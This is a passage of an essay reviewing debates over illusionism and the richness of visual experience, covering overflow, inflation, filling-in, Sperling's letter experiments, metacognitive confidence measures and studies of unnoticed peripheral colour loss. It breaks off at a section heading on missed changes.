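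Dennett and Kinsbourne imagine someone who tampers with your brain on Monday, so that you remember seeing a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, though no such woman was there. You didn't experience her on Sunday, but they grant that on Monday you have a vivid experience of recalling her. A critic of illusionism will say that this experience, at least, can't be an illusion. An illusionist can analyse it too as a state that disposes you to describe her hat and swear that you saw her. The two sides can repeat these replies indefinitely, and no further example will settle the dispute, because they disagree about what would count as explaining an appearance.

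Recent statements are often more cautious. Manzotti and Perconti (2026), in *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons*, give ten arguments for abandoning qualia in Dennett's sense, but insist that "The appearing is real". In their view, the yellow a person sees belongs to the banana in relation to that person's body, so a second yellow inside the person is unnecessary. They also cite the philosopher François Kammerer, who suggests that introspection may represent its own results as basic evidence that needs no support. If so, the "no gap" reply would seem obvious whether or not it was true, just as direct access would on Carruthers's account. This weakens the appeal to obviousness, but it doesn't show the reply is false.

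Manzotti and Perconti concede to their opponents that "qualia" is often a name for what needs explaining, not a theory about it. On the other side, Schwitzgebel thinks that experience is real even though people are bad at describing it. According to Closer To Truth, he argued in 2024 that those who deny the existence of consciousness make their view plausible by defining consciousness in an inflated way that no realist has to accept. He prefers to point to examples, such as pains and visual experiences, and leave open what they have in common. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige write that the few theories that try to predict experience itself, rather than just what people can report or use, must either take on heavy metaphysical commitments or deny what they set out to explain.

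Illusionists and realists may disagree less than they seem to, because "special qualities" can mean two things. Schwitzgebel's cases are a good reason to doubt that experiences have special qualities in the sense of qualities that anyone who has them knows completely. But no experiment described so far counts against special qualities if the term means only that there is something it is like to be in pain.

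### Construction, error and denial

Colour phi does not support both the claim that the brain constructs experience and the claim that people can be wrong about their experience. It is easy to move from the first claim to the second, and then to the claim that there is nothing beyond people's judgments. If the brain delays experience, it constructs an experience of a moving spot, and people report that experience correctly. If it revises memory, people are wrong about what they experienced a moment ago, but the experience of two stationary spots need not have contained any invented motion. Using the effect to argue for both construction and error therefore requires switching from one reading to the other.

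The claim that people can be wrong about their experience also fits badly with the claim that there is nothing beyond their judgments. They can only be wrong if the experience differs from what they judge it to be. This is why Dennett, who denies that there is anything beyond those judgments, allows people something close to infallibility about how things seem to them, as long as others interpret them charitably. Schwitzgebel denies them that authority because he thinks there is an experience for them to get wrong. His evidence of error therefore can't support Dennett's conclusion. At most, it gives people reason to be less confident in rejecting it.

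None of these claims entails that people *infer* what they are experiencing. The best support for inference in Schwitzgebel's essay is his explanation of the mistake about the desk. People ask themselves whether the stapler is clear, look at it, and find that it is. They do the same with the pen and the grain of the wood, and conclude that everything was clear at once. That conclusion depends on the evidence from each look and on an unnoticed assumption that things looked the same before they checked. He suspects he does something similar when he eats a burrito that he knows contains cheese and says it tastes "cheesy" without much idea of what that taste is like.

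If this explanation is right, people should describe their experience differently when they can no longer check each object by looking straight at it. In Schwitzgebel's informal trials, most people did. But he knew what he hoped to hear, and he worries that he may have browbeaten some of them.

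## What an inferential account predicts about the richness of experience

People who infer what they are experiencing needn't be experiencing less than they think, because an inference can have a detailed conclusion. Schwitzgebel's explanation of the mistake about the desk can make it seem otherwise. But in the Bayesian models of perception, for instance, the brain could infer a colour and texture for every part of a scene, and the person could experience all of them. People might also correctly infer that their experience is detailed. A defender of acquaintance could hold that people are directly aware of their experience but that there isn't much of it.

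If experience is sparse but people sincerely believe it is rich, something other than awareness of the experience must have led them to that belief. People who think experience is sparse therefore usually have to appeal to inference about experience to explain why it seems rich. But someone can think that people infer what they experience without thinking that experience is sparse.

The richness of visual experience is puzzling because the eye picks up much less detail away from the centre of gaze. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani explain in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (2026) that the density of cones, the receptors for colour and fine detail, falls more than tenfold within the central few tens of degrees. Eye movements don't make up for this, since someone making a sandwich looks at the bread, the knife and the jar, and hardly ever at the rest of the kitchen. Yet the whole kitchen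 seems detailed almost at once, before they have looked at much of it.

### Four positions

Suppose the guest is looking at the red cup, with a shelf of books off to one side. The guest seems to see a whole row of coloured spines.

In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), the philosopher Ned Block argues that people in this position experience more than they can attend to, hold in mind or report. He calls this overflow. A large store called iconic memory keeps visual information for a few hundred milliseconds after a display disappears. Working memory keeps information much longer but holds far less, perhaps four items. Block takes the larger store as a guide to what people experience. He objects that anyone who thinks experience is sparse has to suppose a peculiar "generic" kind of experience, in which the guest would see books but no particular colours or shapes.

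Daniel Dennett thinks the guest experiences much less. In his view, the guest can find out the colour of any book by glancing at it, and mistakes being able to get this detail easily for already having it. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë developed a related view, in which people use the world as an outside memory that they consult by moving their eyes. Supporters often compare the mistake to thinking that a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever someone opens the door to check.

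The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau and his colleagues propose that the guest has only coarse information about the books but overrates it, which is called inflation. In *Defending subjective inflation*, Knotts, Michel and Odegaard (2020) define inflation in a way experimenters can use. It occurs when people perform equally well in two conditions but give higher ratings of confidence or visibility in one of them. They think inflation affects experience as well as judgment. When a post hides the middle of a horse, the horse seems to continue behind the post, although nobody sees the colour of the hidden part. The books might seem to be there in detail in roughly the same way.

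The last possibility is filling-in. The guest's brain may use what is at the centre of vision, or what it has learned about bookshelves, to supply colours and shapes that the signal from the edge of the eye doesn't contain. The guest then really experiences them. If the guest reports a green spine at the end of the shelf and the spine is black, the guest has described the experience correctly but is wrong about the book. Of the four positions, this one gives inference the largest role in producing what people see, and it implies that experience is richer than the sensory evidence for it.

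Some of these positions can be combined. Beatson and colleagues suggest that the brain fills in the parts of a scene that a person is attending to, while inflation may explain why the rest doesn't look impoverished. *How to get rich from inflation* provisionally defends a reading on which experience away from the focus of attention is genuinely rich but an unreliable guide to the world. Knotts and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged which of two patterns had continuous stripes. People more often chose a pattern that the brain had filled in than one that really was continuous, so filled-in content can be inflated too.

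Inferential theories of perception can also be used to argue against overflow. Gross and Flombaum (2017) argue in *Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?* that probabilistic processing at several levels can explain the memory experiments on which Block relies. If they are right, those experiments don't support overflow, but overflow could still be true.

### Summaries of a scene

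These positions don't specify what form the information about the books takes. In *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?* (2016), Dennett, Cohen and Kanwisher propose that it consists largely of summaries. The guest might learn at a glance that the books are mostly brown and similar in height without learning the colour or height of any one book. Psychologists call such a summary an ensemble representation. Dennett and colleagues conclude that people see more than the handful of objects that working memory can hold, but far less than they think they do.

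People with other views of richness can accept much of this. Block could say that the guest experiences more summaries than they can report, and Lau could say that the guest mistakes a summary for a detailed view. Beatson and colleagues suggest that filling-in might extend a summary of the centre outwards instead of generating each element separately.

*An embarrassment of richnesses* objects that if people experienced only a summary, circles of different sizes seen off to one side would all seem to be the average size. This is a good objection to a theory that uses only averages. But in *Demystifying visual awareness*, Rosenholtz (2020) proposes a much larger set of statistics, which the visual system computes from the image rather than from a list of objects. These statistics could capture the fact that the sizes vary, even if they left unclear which circle was which.

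Correctly reporting a summary of a group, such as its average, doesn't show that a person experienced the individual items. *Ensemble perception without phenomenal awareness of elements* reports that people can judge averages accurately without conscious access to those items. But Hansmann-Roth, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits of visual perception* that people's explicit reports underestimate how much they have taken in about a group.

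### Sensitivity, criterion and confidence

To test for inflation, researchers use signal detection theory to separate how well people can detect something from how readily they say it is there. Suppose someone watches for a faint patch of stripes. On each trial, the visual system produces evidence that varies randomly but tends to be greater when there are stripes. The person answers "yes" if the evidence exceeds a level called the criterion. A "yes" is a hit if the stripes are there and a false alarm if they aren't.

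Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence with stripes and the average without them, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Researchers can't observe the evidence directly, but *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the standard way to calculate sensitivity from people's answers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 84% becomes 1, 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes −1. Lowering the criterion produces more hits and more false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged.

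Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their correct answers from their wrong ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This probability is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to accuracy and 1 if every correct answer was rated above every wrong one. Someone who added a point to every rating would report more confidence, but their metacognitive sensitivity would stay the same.

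### A worked example of inflation

*Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* describes a simple explanation of inflation that Rahnev and colleagues proposed in 2011: people apply the same criterion everywhere, even where the evidence is noisier. In this example, the criterion is 1, and the experimenter gives peripheral stripes more contrast so that people can detect them as well as central ones.

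| | Centre | Periphery |
|---|---|---|
| Average evidence without stripes | 0 | 0 |
| Average evidence with stripes | 2 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2 | 2 |
| Hits | 84% | 91% |
| False alarms | 16% | 25% |

In the centre, the criterion is one standard deviation above the average for noise alone, so noise exceeds it 16% of the time. In the periphery, the criterion is only two-thirds of a standard deviation above that average, so noise exceeds it 25% of the time. If stripes appear on half the trials, people will answer "yes" 50% of the time in the centre and 58% of the time in the periphery.

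We can also describe the same example as an inference that uses a mistaken assumption. Suppose the evidence from the periphery on one trial is 1.2. Someone who assumes that the figures for the centre apply will calculate a 60% probability of stripes. The correct figures for the periphery give 40%. A person who knew how noisy their peripheral vision was would raise the criterion there to 1.5, and the rates would return to 84% and 16%. Winter and Peters, whose simulations Beatson and colleagues discuss, also attribute inflation to wrong assumptions about noise.

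A fixed standard for confidence would have a similar effect. If people feel sure whenever the evidence exceeds 2, they will be sure of 14% of their false alarms in the centre and 36% of those in the periphery.

Hits and false alarms can't show that this explanation is correct. If the noise in the periphery were the same as in the centre, the stripes averaged 2, and people lowered their criterion to 0.67, the rates would again be 91% and 25%. (Critics have also questioned the earlier experiments that suggested people use a single criterion.)

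The rates also don't show whether people who give a false alarm experience stripes or are just more willing to say "yes". Real participants do say "yes" more often in the periphery, even when the experimenter tells them after each trial whether they were right. Knotts and colleagues compare this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines still looks longer to people who know they are equal. *Deflating inflation* (Abid, 2019) recommends staying agnostic about whether inflation affects experience, because biases in judgment, such as racial prejudice, can resist correction too. Knotts and colleagues reply that such prejudices are unlikely to affect judgments about faint stripes. That seems right, but their comparison is also imperfect. People who know about the Müller-Lyer illusion can correct their answers even though the lines still look different, whereas these participants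 kept giving biased answers.

### What each position predicts

The table lists the expected results of four kinds of test. In cued recall, people see a display, and after it vanishes a cue indicates which part of it to report. An experimenter might also remove the colour from the edge of a scene while people are looking elsewhere, to see whether they notice.

| Test | Overflow | Easy access | Inflation | Filling-in | Does it separate the positions? |
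|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cued recall | The cue helps because people experienced all the items | The cue helps only if an unconscious or partial trace remains | The cue helps if a coarse trace remains | The cue helps, and errors lean towards what people expected | **No**, if the only finding is that the cue helps |
| Confidence in unattended items, with accuracy equal | No bias predicted | Too high beforehand; no clear prediction after each answer | Higher than for attended items | High even where the supplied detail is wrong | Partly |
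| Unnoticed removal of detail | Experience changes, but people don't retain or compare it | Experience barely changes, because it never contained the detail | People judge what is left to be detailed | The brain replaces the missing detail | **No**, if the only finding is that people don't notice |
| Effect of expectation | None required | Changes what people think they would find | May change how readily they say something is there | Changes which colour or shape they see | Yes, if the test measures appearance |

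Cued recall alone is not a decisive test of the easy-access view. The view seems to predict that a cue will be useless once the display has gone, because there is nothing left to look at. But a defender can say that the brain keeps an unconscious trace of the display, and that people become conscious of an item only when the cue directs them to it. The letter experiments that began this debate therefore need some further measure to test the view.

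In *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025) measured confidence and, before collecting their data, stated what each result would mean. If people are as conscious of what is in iconic memory as of what is in working memory, their metacognitive sensitivity should be about equal for the two. If inflation occurs, they should be more confident about iconic memory than about working memory when their accuracy is the same. The first prediction assumes that metacognitive sensitivity indicates how conscious people are of something. Block could reject that assumption, because judging one's own accuracy is a way of accessing information, and he thinks that experience exceeds what people can access.

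Confidence is different from how clearly people see. *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* discusses cases in which people feel confident about which way a pattern tilts but report not seeing the pattern. So inflated confidence could explain why the periphery looks rich only if people also gave inflated reports of visibility.

All four positions can explain why people fail to notice that colour or detail has gone. Each describes a different experience, but people would give the same report in every case. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) describes a general problem called conceptual bleed. Researchers have to decide whether an answer or a button press reveals an experience, a judgment or a memory, and they tend to decide according to the theory they already hold.

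Expectation is more promising, because filling-in predicts a specific error. If the brain supplies a banana's usual colour, a grey banana should look slightly yellow, especially in peripheral vision, where the signal is less precise. A general willingness to say "yes" wouldn't produce a shift towards one colour.

A test of this prediction has to measure how things look to people, not what they guess. *Symposium on Haun, Tononi, Koch, and Tsuchiya* explains that some researchers who think experience is rich would like people to describe or draw what they see in their own way. Hirschhorn and Mudrik (2024), in *More than words*, asked people for five words about a picture they had seen for 67 milliseconds. People often named things that weren't in the picture, some of which fitted the scene's general theme. They may have experienced these things, or may only have worked out that such a scene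 would probably contain them.

A matching task leaves less room for this kind of guessing. In *Prediction shapes peripheral appearance* (2018), Valsecchi, Koenderink and colleagues asked people to match distorted shapes and images in the periphery with ones in the centre. Their matches were less distorted than the real images and had sharper edges. Poor resolution could explain why people missed some of the distortion, but it wouldn't obviously make edges look sharper. Valsecchi and colleagues conclude that assumptions about how things would look in central vision affect how they look in the periphery.

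### Whether people believe that they see everything in detail

Richness can be an illusion only if people believe their experience is richer than it is. Researchers have often assumed that people believe this. In their later article, Kim and Chong point out that the evidence for this assumption has traditionally come from anecdotes, some of them the researchers' own.

In *Observers overestimate how much they see across the visual field*, Cohen, Feibes and Shanahan (2025) asked people how far from the centre of their vision they could still tell Taylor Swift from Margot Robbie. People answered by moving an arm outwards on a mechanical device. They predicted 53 degrees, but managed only 17 when the researchers tested them inside a display dome. They also greatly overestimated how well they could judge objects, colours and whole scenes.

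So people greatly overestimate their peripheral vision. But they don't seem to think it is equally good everywhere, since they expected to fail well before the edge of the dome, which extended about 90 degrees to each side. They were also predicting what they could do, not describing an experience they were having, and a person can overestimate how far they can throw a ball without being wrong about how it feels to throw one.

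Kim and Chong (2024), in *Metacognition of perceptual resolution across and around the visual field*, tested what people know about their vision while they are using it. Participants saw nine faces, one in the centre and the others 4 or 10 degrees away, and had to find the one that lacked fine detail, though sometimes none did. Someone who knows they see best in the centre can reason that they would have noticed a degraded face there, so it must be further out. Participants' guesses followed this pattern. Their knowledge was only partial, because they didn't allow for smaller differences in resolution between directions, such as above and to the side. This knowledge also seems separate from what people know about eyesight in general, because that general knowledge was not enough to guide their guesses.

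The study *Underconfidence in peripheral vision* concludes from people's confidence ratings that "we actually know that peripheral vision is poor". But in *Near-optimal metacognition across the visual periphery*, Odegaard and Pruitt (2024) mention that people report surprise when they do badly on peripheral vision tasks, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Perhaps people know that they see less well at the edge of their vision but don't know how much less.

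People who call their vision uniform may mean only that it doesn't look blurred. *What is visible across the visual field?* quotes the vision scientist Stuart Anstis, who pointed out that we can't see bacteria with the naked eye, yet this limit never makes the world look blurred. The visual system can't register the absence of detail that it has no way to represent. A guest who says that the bookshelf doesn't look blurred could therefore be right, even if they see very little of its detail. Similarly, Noë thinks people ordinarily believe that the detail is out in the world and within easy reach, not all in their minds at once. If so, they are not making the mistake that Dennett describes.

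Some people told Schwitzgebel that they saw a fairly wide area of a desk clearly. They were claiming more than an absence of blur, though they didn't claim to see everything in view clearly.

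## Tests with briefly shown letters

People who glance at a card of letters often insist that they saw more letters than they can name. Asking them to list every letter can't show whether they are right, because they forget some letters while naming others. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, solved this problem by borrowing a method from school exams, in which a teacher estimates how much a pupil knows by asking a few questions that the pupil can't predict.

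### Sperling's experiment

Sperling tested five observers intensively, showing them each card for a twentieth of a second. When he asked them to report every letter, they got about four right on average, regardless of how he arranged the letters or how many more he added. Showing six-letter cards for as long as half a second made no difference.

His largest cards had twelve letters and digits in three rows of four. Observers who tried to report them all averaged 4.3. In another version, a high, middle or low tone sounded as the card disappeared and told the observer which row to write down. Observers then got about three of the four symbols right. Since they couldn't predict the tone, they must have had about as much information on the other two rows:

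symbols available = share of the row correct × symbols on the card = 0.76 × 12 ≈ 9.1

The figure ranged from 8.1 to 11.0 across observers. When the tone came a second late, observers got only 38% of the row right and the figure fell to about 4.6 symbols, hardly more than they could report without a tone.

Most observers said the card still looked readable when they heard a tone 150 milliseconds after the light went off. Sperling concluded that the information persists for a moment as a fading visual image. But nobody reported nine symbols on a single trial. The calculation shows how much information observers could draw on if told where to look, and they may not have identified a letter until the tone directed them to it.

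### What the tone does

Block thinks observers experience the specific shapes of all or nearly all the letters, and that the tone only determines which ones reach working memory before the rest fade. This is his main example of overflow. His view fits what observers say, and the information they say they saw turns out to be available.

On a rival reading, the tone changes what observers experience. A defender of the easy-access view can say that the tone might make an unconscious trace of the row conscious. Or, as Hirschhorn and Mudrik explain, observers might see letter-like shapes in every row without seeing which letters they are, and the tone might help them resolve the ambiguity. All these accounts predict that only an early tone will help.

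Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues describe a later experiment that seemed to favour Block. People saw rows of coloured letters and had to remember letters from one row and also judge whether the colours in a row were varied or similar. They judged the colours well even in rows they had not been told to remember. Block argued that they must have been conscious of the individual colours, since the judgment depends on them. But a person could register the colours unconsciously, or see that a row was colourful without seeing the colour of each letter. Judging the colours also seemed not to make people worse at the letter task, though Hirschhorn and Mudrik cite a newer study which found that it did in peripheral vision.

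### What observers say they saw

The overflow argument relies on observers' reports that they saw all the letters, but researchers had rarely collected such reports systematically. Cova, Gaillard and Kammerer, in *Is the phenomenological overflow argument really supported by subjective reports?*, repeated Sperling's experiment and a related one with rectangles, and used questionnaires and interviews to ask people what they thought they had experienced. According to Kim and Chong, people given the option of describing partial awareness reported partial and generic experiences. Cova and colleagues conclude that the reports don't support overflow.

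"I saw all the letters" can mean that the person saw letters all over the card, with no part looking blank, or that they saw which letter each one was. Similarly, a spectator can say they saw the whole crowd without claiming to have seen every face. The new reports suggest that people in letter experiments mostly mean something like the first meaning.

This removes much of the reason for believing that people experience every letter in detail, but it doesn't refute Block. People can describe only what they have access to. If they lack access to the detail of most letters, we should expect vague descriptions even from people who experienced that detail. But for the same reason, Block can't use testimony as direct evidence for the inaccessible detail.

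Whether the inferential account applies here also depends on what observers report. Schwitzgebel explained the mistake about the desk by supposing that people check a few objects and conclude that everything was clear. Observers might similarly make out four letters and conclude that they saw all twelve just as well. But if they claim only a vague impression of the other eight, they haven't made that mistake. Comay and colleagues mention, however, that people fail to detect unexpected items in the uncued parts of displays like Sperling's. A person who reports letters everywhere may therefore still be relying partly on what they expected to be there.

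### Confidence in brief memories

Comay and colleagues used confidence to study how conscious people are of what is in iconic memory, the short-lived store that Block relies on. Their study was a registered report, so they submitted the method and planned analyses for review before collecting data. The final sample had 101 participants. It excluded another 40 who completed the experiment but had too few usable trials under rules set in advance. Including them did not change the main results.

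A ring of coloured letters appeared for a quarter of a second. After a delay, one of the letters appeared in the centre of the screen, with dots marking all the positions in the ring. Participants clicked on the position where they thought that letter had been, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The delay was either a quarter of a second, short enough that iconic memory could still help, or eight seconds, long enough that participants had to rely on working memory.

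The computer added a letter to the next ring after a correct answer and removed one after a mistake, separately for each delay. This kept accuracy close to 50% in both conditions. Participants could handle more letters after the short delay, as expected from Sperling's work, but the advantage was modest.

Participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better after the long delay. This metacognitive sensitivity differed by about 0.03 between the delays, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference was small, but it counted as meaningful under the rule the researchers had set in advance. Mixing easy and hard trials can artificially raise the measure, but the number of letters varied more after the short delay, so any such effect should have raised the score for iconic memory more. The difference also remained when Comay and colleagues looked only at each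 person's most common ring size.

The researchers had expected people to be more confident after the short delay, as inflation predicts, but the planned analysis found they were less confident. This result is shaky because a later analysis that allowed for differences between participants fitted the data much better and found no overall difference in confidence. An intermediate analysis had found slightly higher confidence in wrong answers after the short delay, as some earlier work on inflation had, but that effect disappeared in the better-fitting analysis.

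So the experiment gives no good evidence of inflation, but it wasn't a strong test. Researchers have mostly found inflation by comparing the edge of vision with the centre, or unattended things with attended ones. Here the letters were about nine degrees from the centre in both conditions, and only the delay differed.

The short delay may also have been too long to show iconic memory at its best. One of Sperling's observers lost most of the extra letters within about a quarter of a second, and participants in this experiment still had to read the central letter and search their memory for it. That might be why their advantage was modest, whereas Sperling's observers had roughly doubled their score.

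### Pointing to a place or naming a letter

Earlier experiments seemed to show that people know as much about the accuracy of their sensory memory as of their working memory. In *The quality of perception without attention*, Vandenbroucke (2013) describes two that she ran with colleagues. In the first, people saw a set of white rectangles for a quarter of a second and then, one or two seconds later, another set in which one rectangle might have turned. They said whether it had turned and whether they were sure, doubtful or guessing.

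A marker showed participants which rectangle to judge. In the test of sensory memory, the marker appeared before the second set, 50 milliseconds or one second after the first set had disappeared. In the test of working memory, it appeared only after the second set was on the screen, when the new rectangles would have overwritten any sensory memory of the old ones. The researchers again adjusted the number of items to keep accuracy about equal, this time at roughly 75%.

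Metacognitive sensitivity with the earliest marker did not differ detectably from that for working memory, and it was higher with the one-second marker. Vandenbroucke and colleagues took this as evidence that the impression of seeing more than we can attend to is accurate.

Comay and colleagues, following the philosopher Ian Phillips, think this conclusion is too broad because of the marker. It showed people which rectangle mattered well before they had to compare it with the new one, so they could turn their attention to whatever they remembered of it. Their knowing how well they remembered that rectangle doesn't show that they were equally conscious of the unmarked ones. In the newer experiment, participants didn't know which letter mattered until the question appeared, and nothing indicated where it had been.

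This is only a partial improvement. Once the letter K appears in the centre of the screen, a person can search their memory for a K and attend to it before clicking. It is hard to see how anyone could ask about a single letter without drawing attention to it.

The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to. In the first experiment with rectangles, people said "changed" more readily in the sensory conditions, and such a bias can distort measures of metacognition. Vandenbroucke and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 24 people reported which way an arrow had turned. The arrows always turned. With the one-second marker, metacognitive sensitivity still matched that for working memory. With the earliest marker, it was lower than for working memory, as Comay and colleagues later found, although a second measure showed no reliable difference.

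The results for iconic memory differ mainly by task. People judged their accuracy about as well for iconic memory as for working memory when they only had to detect a change, but apparently less well for iconic memory when they had to say which way something had turned or where it had been. The sensory memory that still matched working memory in the second experiment was a longer-lasting kind, which Comay and colleagues did not test.

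### Whether confidence measures consciousness

Both groups assume that metacognitive sensitivity indicates how conscious people are of what they remember. One reason to think so is that a person who is often right but can't tell when resembles someone with blindsight, whose guesses are better than they realise. Supporters of rich experience have used the measure themselves. Comay and colleagues also cite Michel's argument that doubts about the measure apply to almost every measure of consciousness, and that much of science and social life assumes people's reports about themselves are reliable.

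But people can have the same accuracy and different metacognitive sensitivity because they remember different things. Suppose two people see a ring of eight letters:

- Ana remembers exactly where three letters were and nothing about the other five. If the question is about one of the three, she is right and sure. Otherwise she guesses among the five remaining positions. She is right 3/8 + (5/8 × 1/5) = 50% of the time.
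- Ben remembers roughly where every letter was, and can narrow each one down to two neighbouring positions. He is also right 50% of the time, but always equally unsure.

Ana's metacognitive sensitivity is 0.875, because she is sure of three-quarters of her correct answers and none of her wrong ones. Ben's is 0.5, yet he remembers something about all eight letters, so it would be odd to conclude from his score that he experienced less of the ring than Ana did.

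Eight seconds of rehearsal might make people more like Ana by giving them time to find out which letters they had kept. Comay and colleagues suggest that longer reflection and forgetting could explain their result even if experience is rich. The experiment with arrows counts somewhat against this explanation, because people answered after about the same interval in the iconic and working memory conditions, but its evidence for a difference between the two conditions was fairly weak.

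Confidence can also diverge from accuracy within working memory, which is the standard for conscious information in these experiments. *Accuracy and confidence of visual short-term memory do not go hand-in-hand* describes a study where people remembered a striped pattern and sometimes saw a second one during the delay. The second pattern made them less accurate only if its tilt was different enough from the first, but their confidence did not depend on the tilt in the same way.

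Even if we accept the measure, Comay and colleagues did not find that iconic memory is unconscious. Confidence tracked accuracy better than chance after the short delay, so people had conscious access to at least some of what they remembered. If Block rejects the measure because judging one's own accuracy is itself a form of access, equal metacognitive sensitivity would not have given his view much support either.

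### Free descriptions

A question about one letter can miss much of what someone experienced. A participant who can't say where the K was may still have seen a ring of brightly coloured, letter-like figures. Some researchers have therefore let people describe brief displays in their own words. Chuyin and colleagues asked people to describe a photograph in five words, and scored each word by how often other people used it for the same photograph rather than for others. Scores were high even when the photograph was shown for only 67 milliseconds, and the researchers concluded that a brief glance gives people a detailed and specific experience.

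Hirschhorn and Mudrik tested whether this score measures richness. They repeated the experiment with ordinary, blurred and black-and-white versions of the photographs, using more than 200 people for each version, then ran it all again with new participants. If the score measures richness, it should fall when a picture loses its colour or fine detail.

| Average word score | First study | Second study |
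|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 0.959 | 0.964 |
| Blurred pictures | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| Black-and-white pictures | 0.964 | 0.967 |

Removing all colour never lowered the score. Blurring lowered it slightly, and only in the second study, although other viewers had rated their experience of the blurred pictures about half as rich. Words rare in English tended to score higher, which suggests that the measure partly reflects vocabulary. The score also depends on the other pictures in the set. If every photograph showed the Eiffel Tower from a different angle, people would use the same words for all of them and the scores would drop, however detailed each experience was.

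Words for absent things that fitted the scene, such as a horse or a book, made up 4% to 7% of the scored words. People were less confident about these things than about things that really were there, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. We might expect equal confidence if they had simply experienced the absent things. Hirschhorn and Mudrik think that at least some of these words were guesses from the general theme, though people might also be less sure of something they experienced faintly.

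Kim and Chong cite free reports as evidence that people can say much more about a brief scene than researchers once thought. The word scores are poor support for this, but they don't show that experience is sparse either. Hirschhorn and Mudrik suggest that drawings might work better, but warn that people may also draw what they know about a scene instead of what they saw.

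## Tests with peripheral vision and unnoticed events

In the letter experiments, researchers ask people about a display after it has disappeared. In tests of peripheral vision, the edge of a scene stays in view, so researchers can change it while people look at the middle and find out what they notice. Away from the centre of gaze, people are worse at seeing detail and telling colours apart. Crowding, in which neighbouring objects make each other hard to identify, also increases. These limits add to the puzzle of why a whole scene seems detailed and colourful.

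The puzzle may be smaller for colour than for fine detail. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* reports that people can see basic colours surprisingly far from the centre of vision if the coloured things are large enough. In *What is visible across the visual field?*, Andrew Haun applied a model of human vision to photographs of colourful natural scenes. The model represented the periphery on a coarser scale, but he found no large qualitative difference between the periphery and the centre in colourfulness or sharpness. If Haun is right, a scene may look colourful at the edges largely because the eyes detect colour there.

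People also notice some of the detail they lose in peripheral vision. Beatson and colleagues describe the honeycomb illusion, a regular pattern of hexagons with short lines attached at the corners. People see the hexagons everywhere but the lines only near the point they are looking at, and moving their eyes around doesn't make the pattern look uniform. So whatever makes ordinary scenes seem uniform doesn't work on every image.

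### Removing the colour

In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) tested whether people notice when colour disappears from the edges of their vision. They gave 160 people virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes and showed panoramic videos of real places, such as a symphony rehearsal. The participants had no task except to look around naturally. Seven seconds into the fifth video, the colour began to fade outside a circle that stayed centred on wherever the person was looking. After five seconds everything outside the circle was grey, and it stayed grey for the remaining eight seconds.

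For a quarter of the participants, the circle had a radius of 10 degrees, which is about 10 centimetres at arm's length, and covered less than 5% of the visual field. Of this group, 30% noticed nothing. The figure rose to 50% with a radius of 17.5 degrees, 65% with 25 degrees and 83% with 32.5 degrees. The researchers counted people as unaware only if they answered "no" to four increasingly pointed questions, the last about the colours, and then, after seeing the change again, confirmed that they had missed it the first time.

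Most people noticed the loss of colour when the circle was smallest, so they must have been getting some information about colour from outside it. The largest circle, with which most people noticed nothing, took up roughly a third of the headset's view. Colour also faded gradually inside each circle, starting 4 degrees from the centre, so there was no sharp border to notice.

When the researchers put people back in the scene and pointed out what had happened, everyone could see that the edges were grey and was astonished to have missed it, so their eyes could register the change. In a second experiment, 20 people who had already taken part watched for the colour to disappear and pressed a button when it did. On average, they noticed half the time when the circle's radius was 37.5 degrees, close to the 45-degree limit of the headset's view. Cohen and colleagues conclude that people can miss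 a loss of colour from most of the visual world even when they are looking out for it, but this is an extrapolation, because the headset covered only part of the visual field.

It is harder to say what the people who noticed nothing experienced. They may have experienced little colour at the edges to begin with, so removing it made little difference. Or they may have experienced the colour and then the grey without comparing the two. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unable in principle to rule out the second possibility, but they would find it surprising if people were aware of such a striking change and forgot it immediately. That seems right for a sudden change, but less clearly so for a five-second fade, which may have had no striking moment to remember.

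People may instead have gone on seeing colour because the brain supplied it. But a grey picture still signals to the eye that things are grey, and a brain that combines signals with expectations should give that clear signal considerable weight. Everyone also saw the grey as soon as they attended to it, so the brain would have to supply colour mainly where people aren't attending. Beatson and colleagues suggest nearly the reverse, that filling-in works mainly at places people attend to.

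In *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) asked whether memory supplies the missing colour. Twelve people studied five scenes in virtual reality. Later they saw either part of a scene they had studied or a plain grey image, then turned their heads towards the neighbouring part of the scene. On the final trial, only a circle in the middle of this view was in colour. A third of the people who had just seen part of the scene noticed that the rest was grey, compared with none of those who had just seen the grey image.

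With six people in each group, this apparently means that two people in the first group noticed the missing colour and nobody in the second did. If two of the twelve were going to notice anyway, both would end up in the first group about 23% of the time. The direction of the result is still interesting. Zivsak and colleagues suggest that memory supports the impression of a richly coloured world. But if memory filled in the missing colour, a reminder of the scene should have made people *less* likely to notice its absence. A simpler explanation is that people knew from the reminder what colours to expect, and some of them noticed the mismatch.

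### Missed changes and missed gorillas

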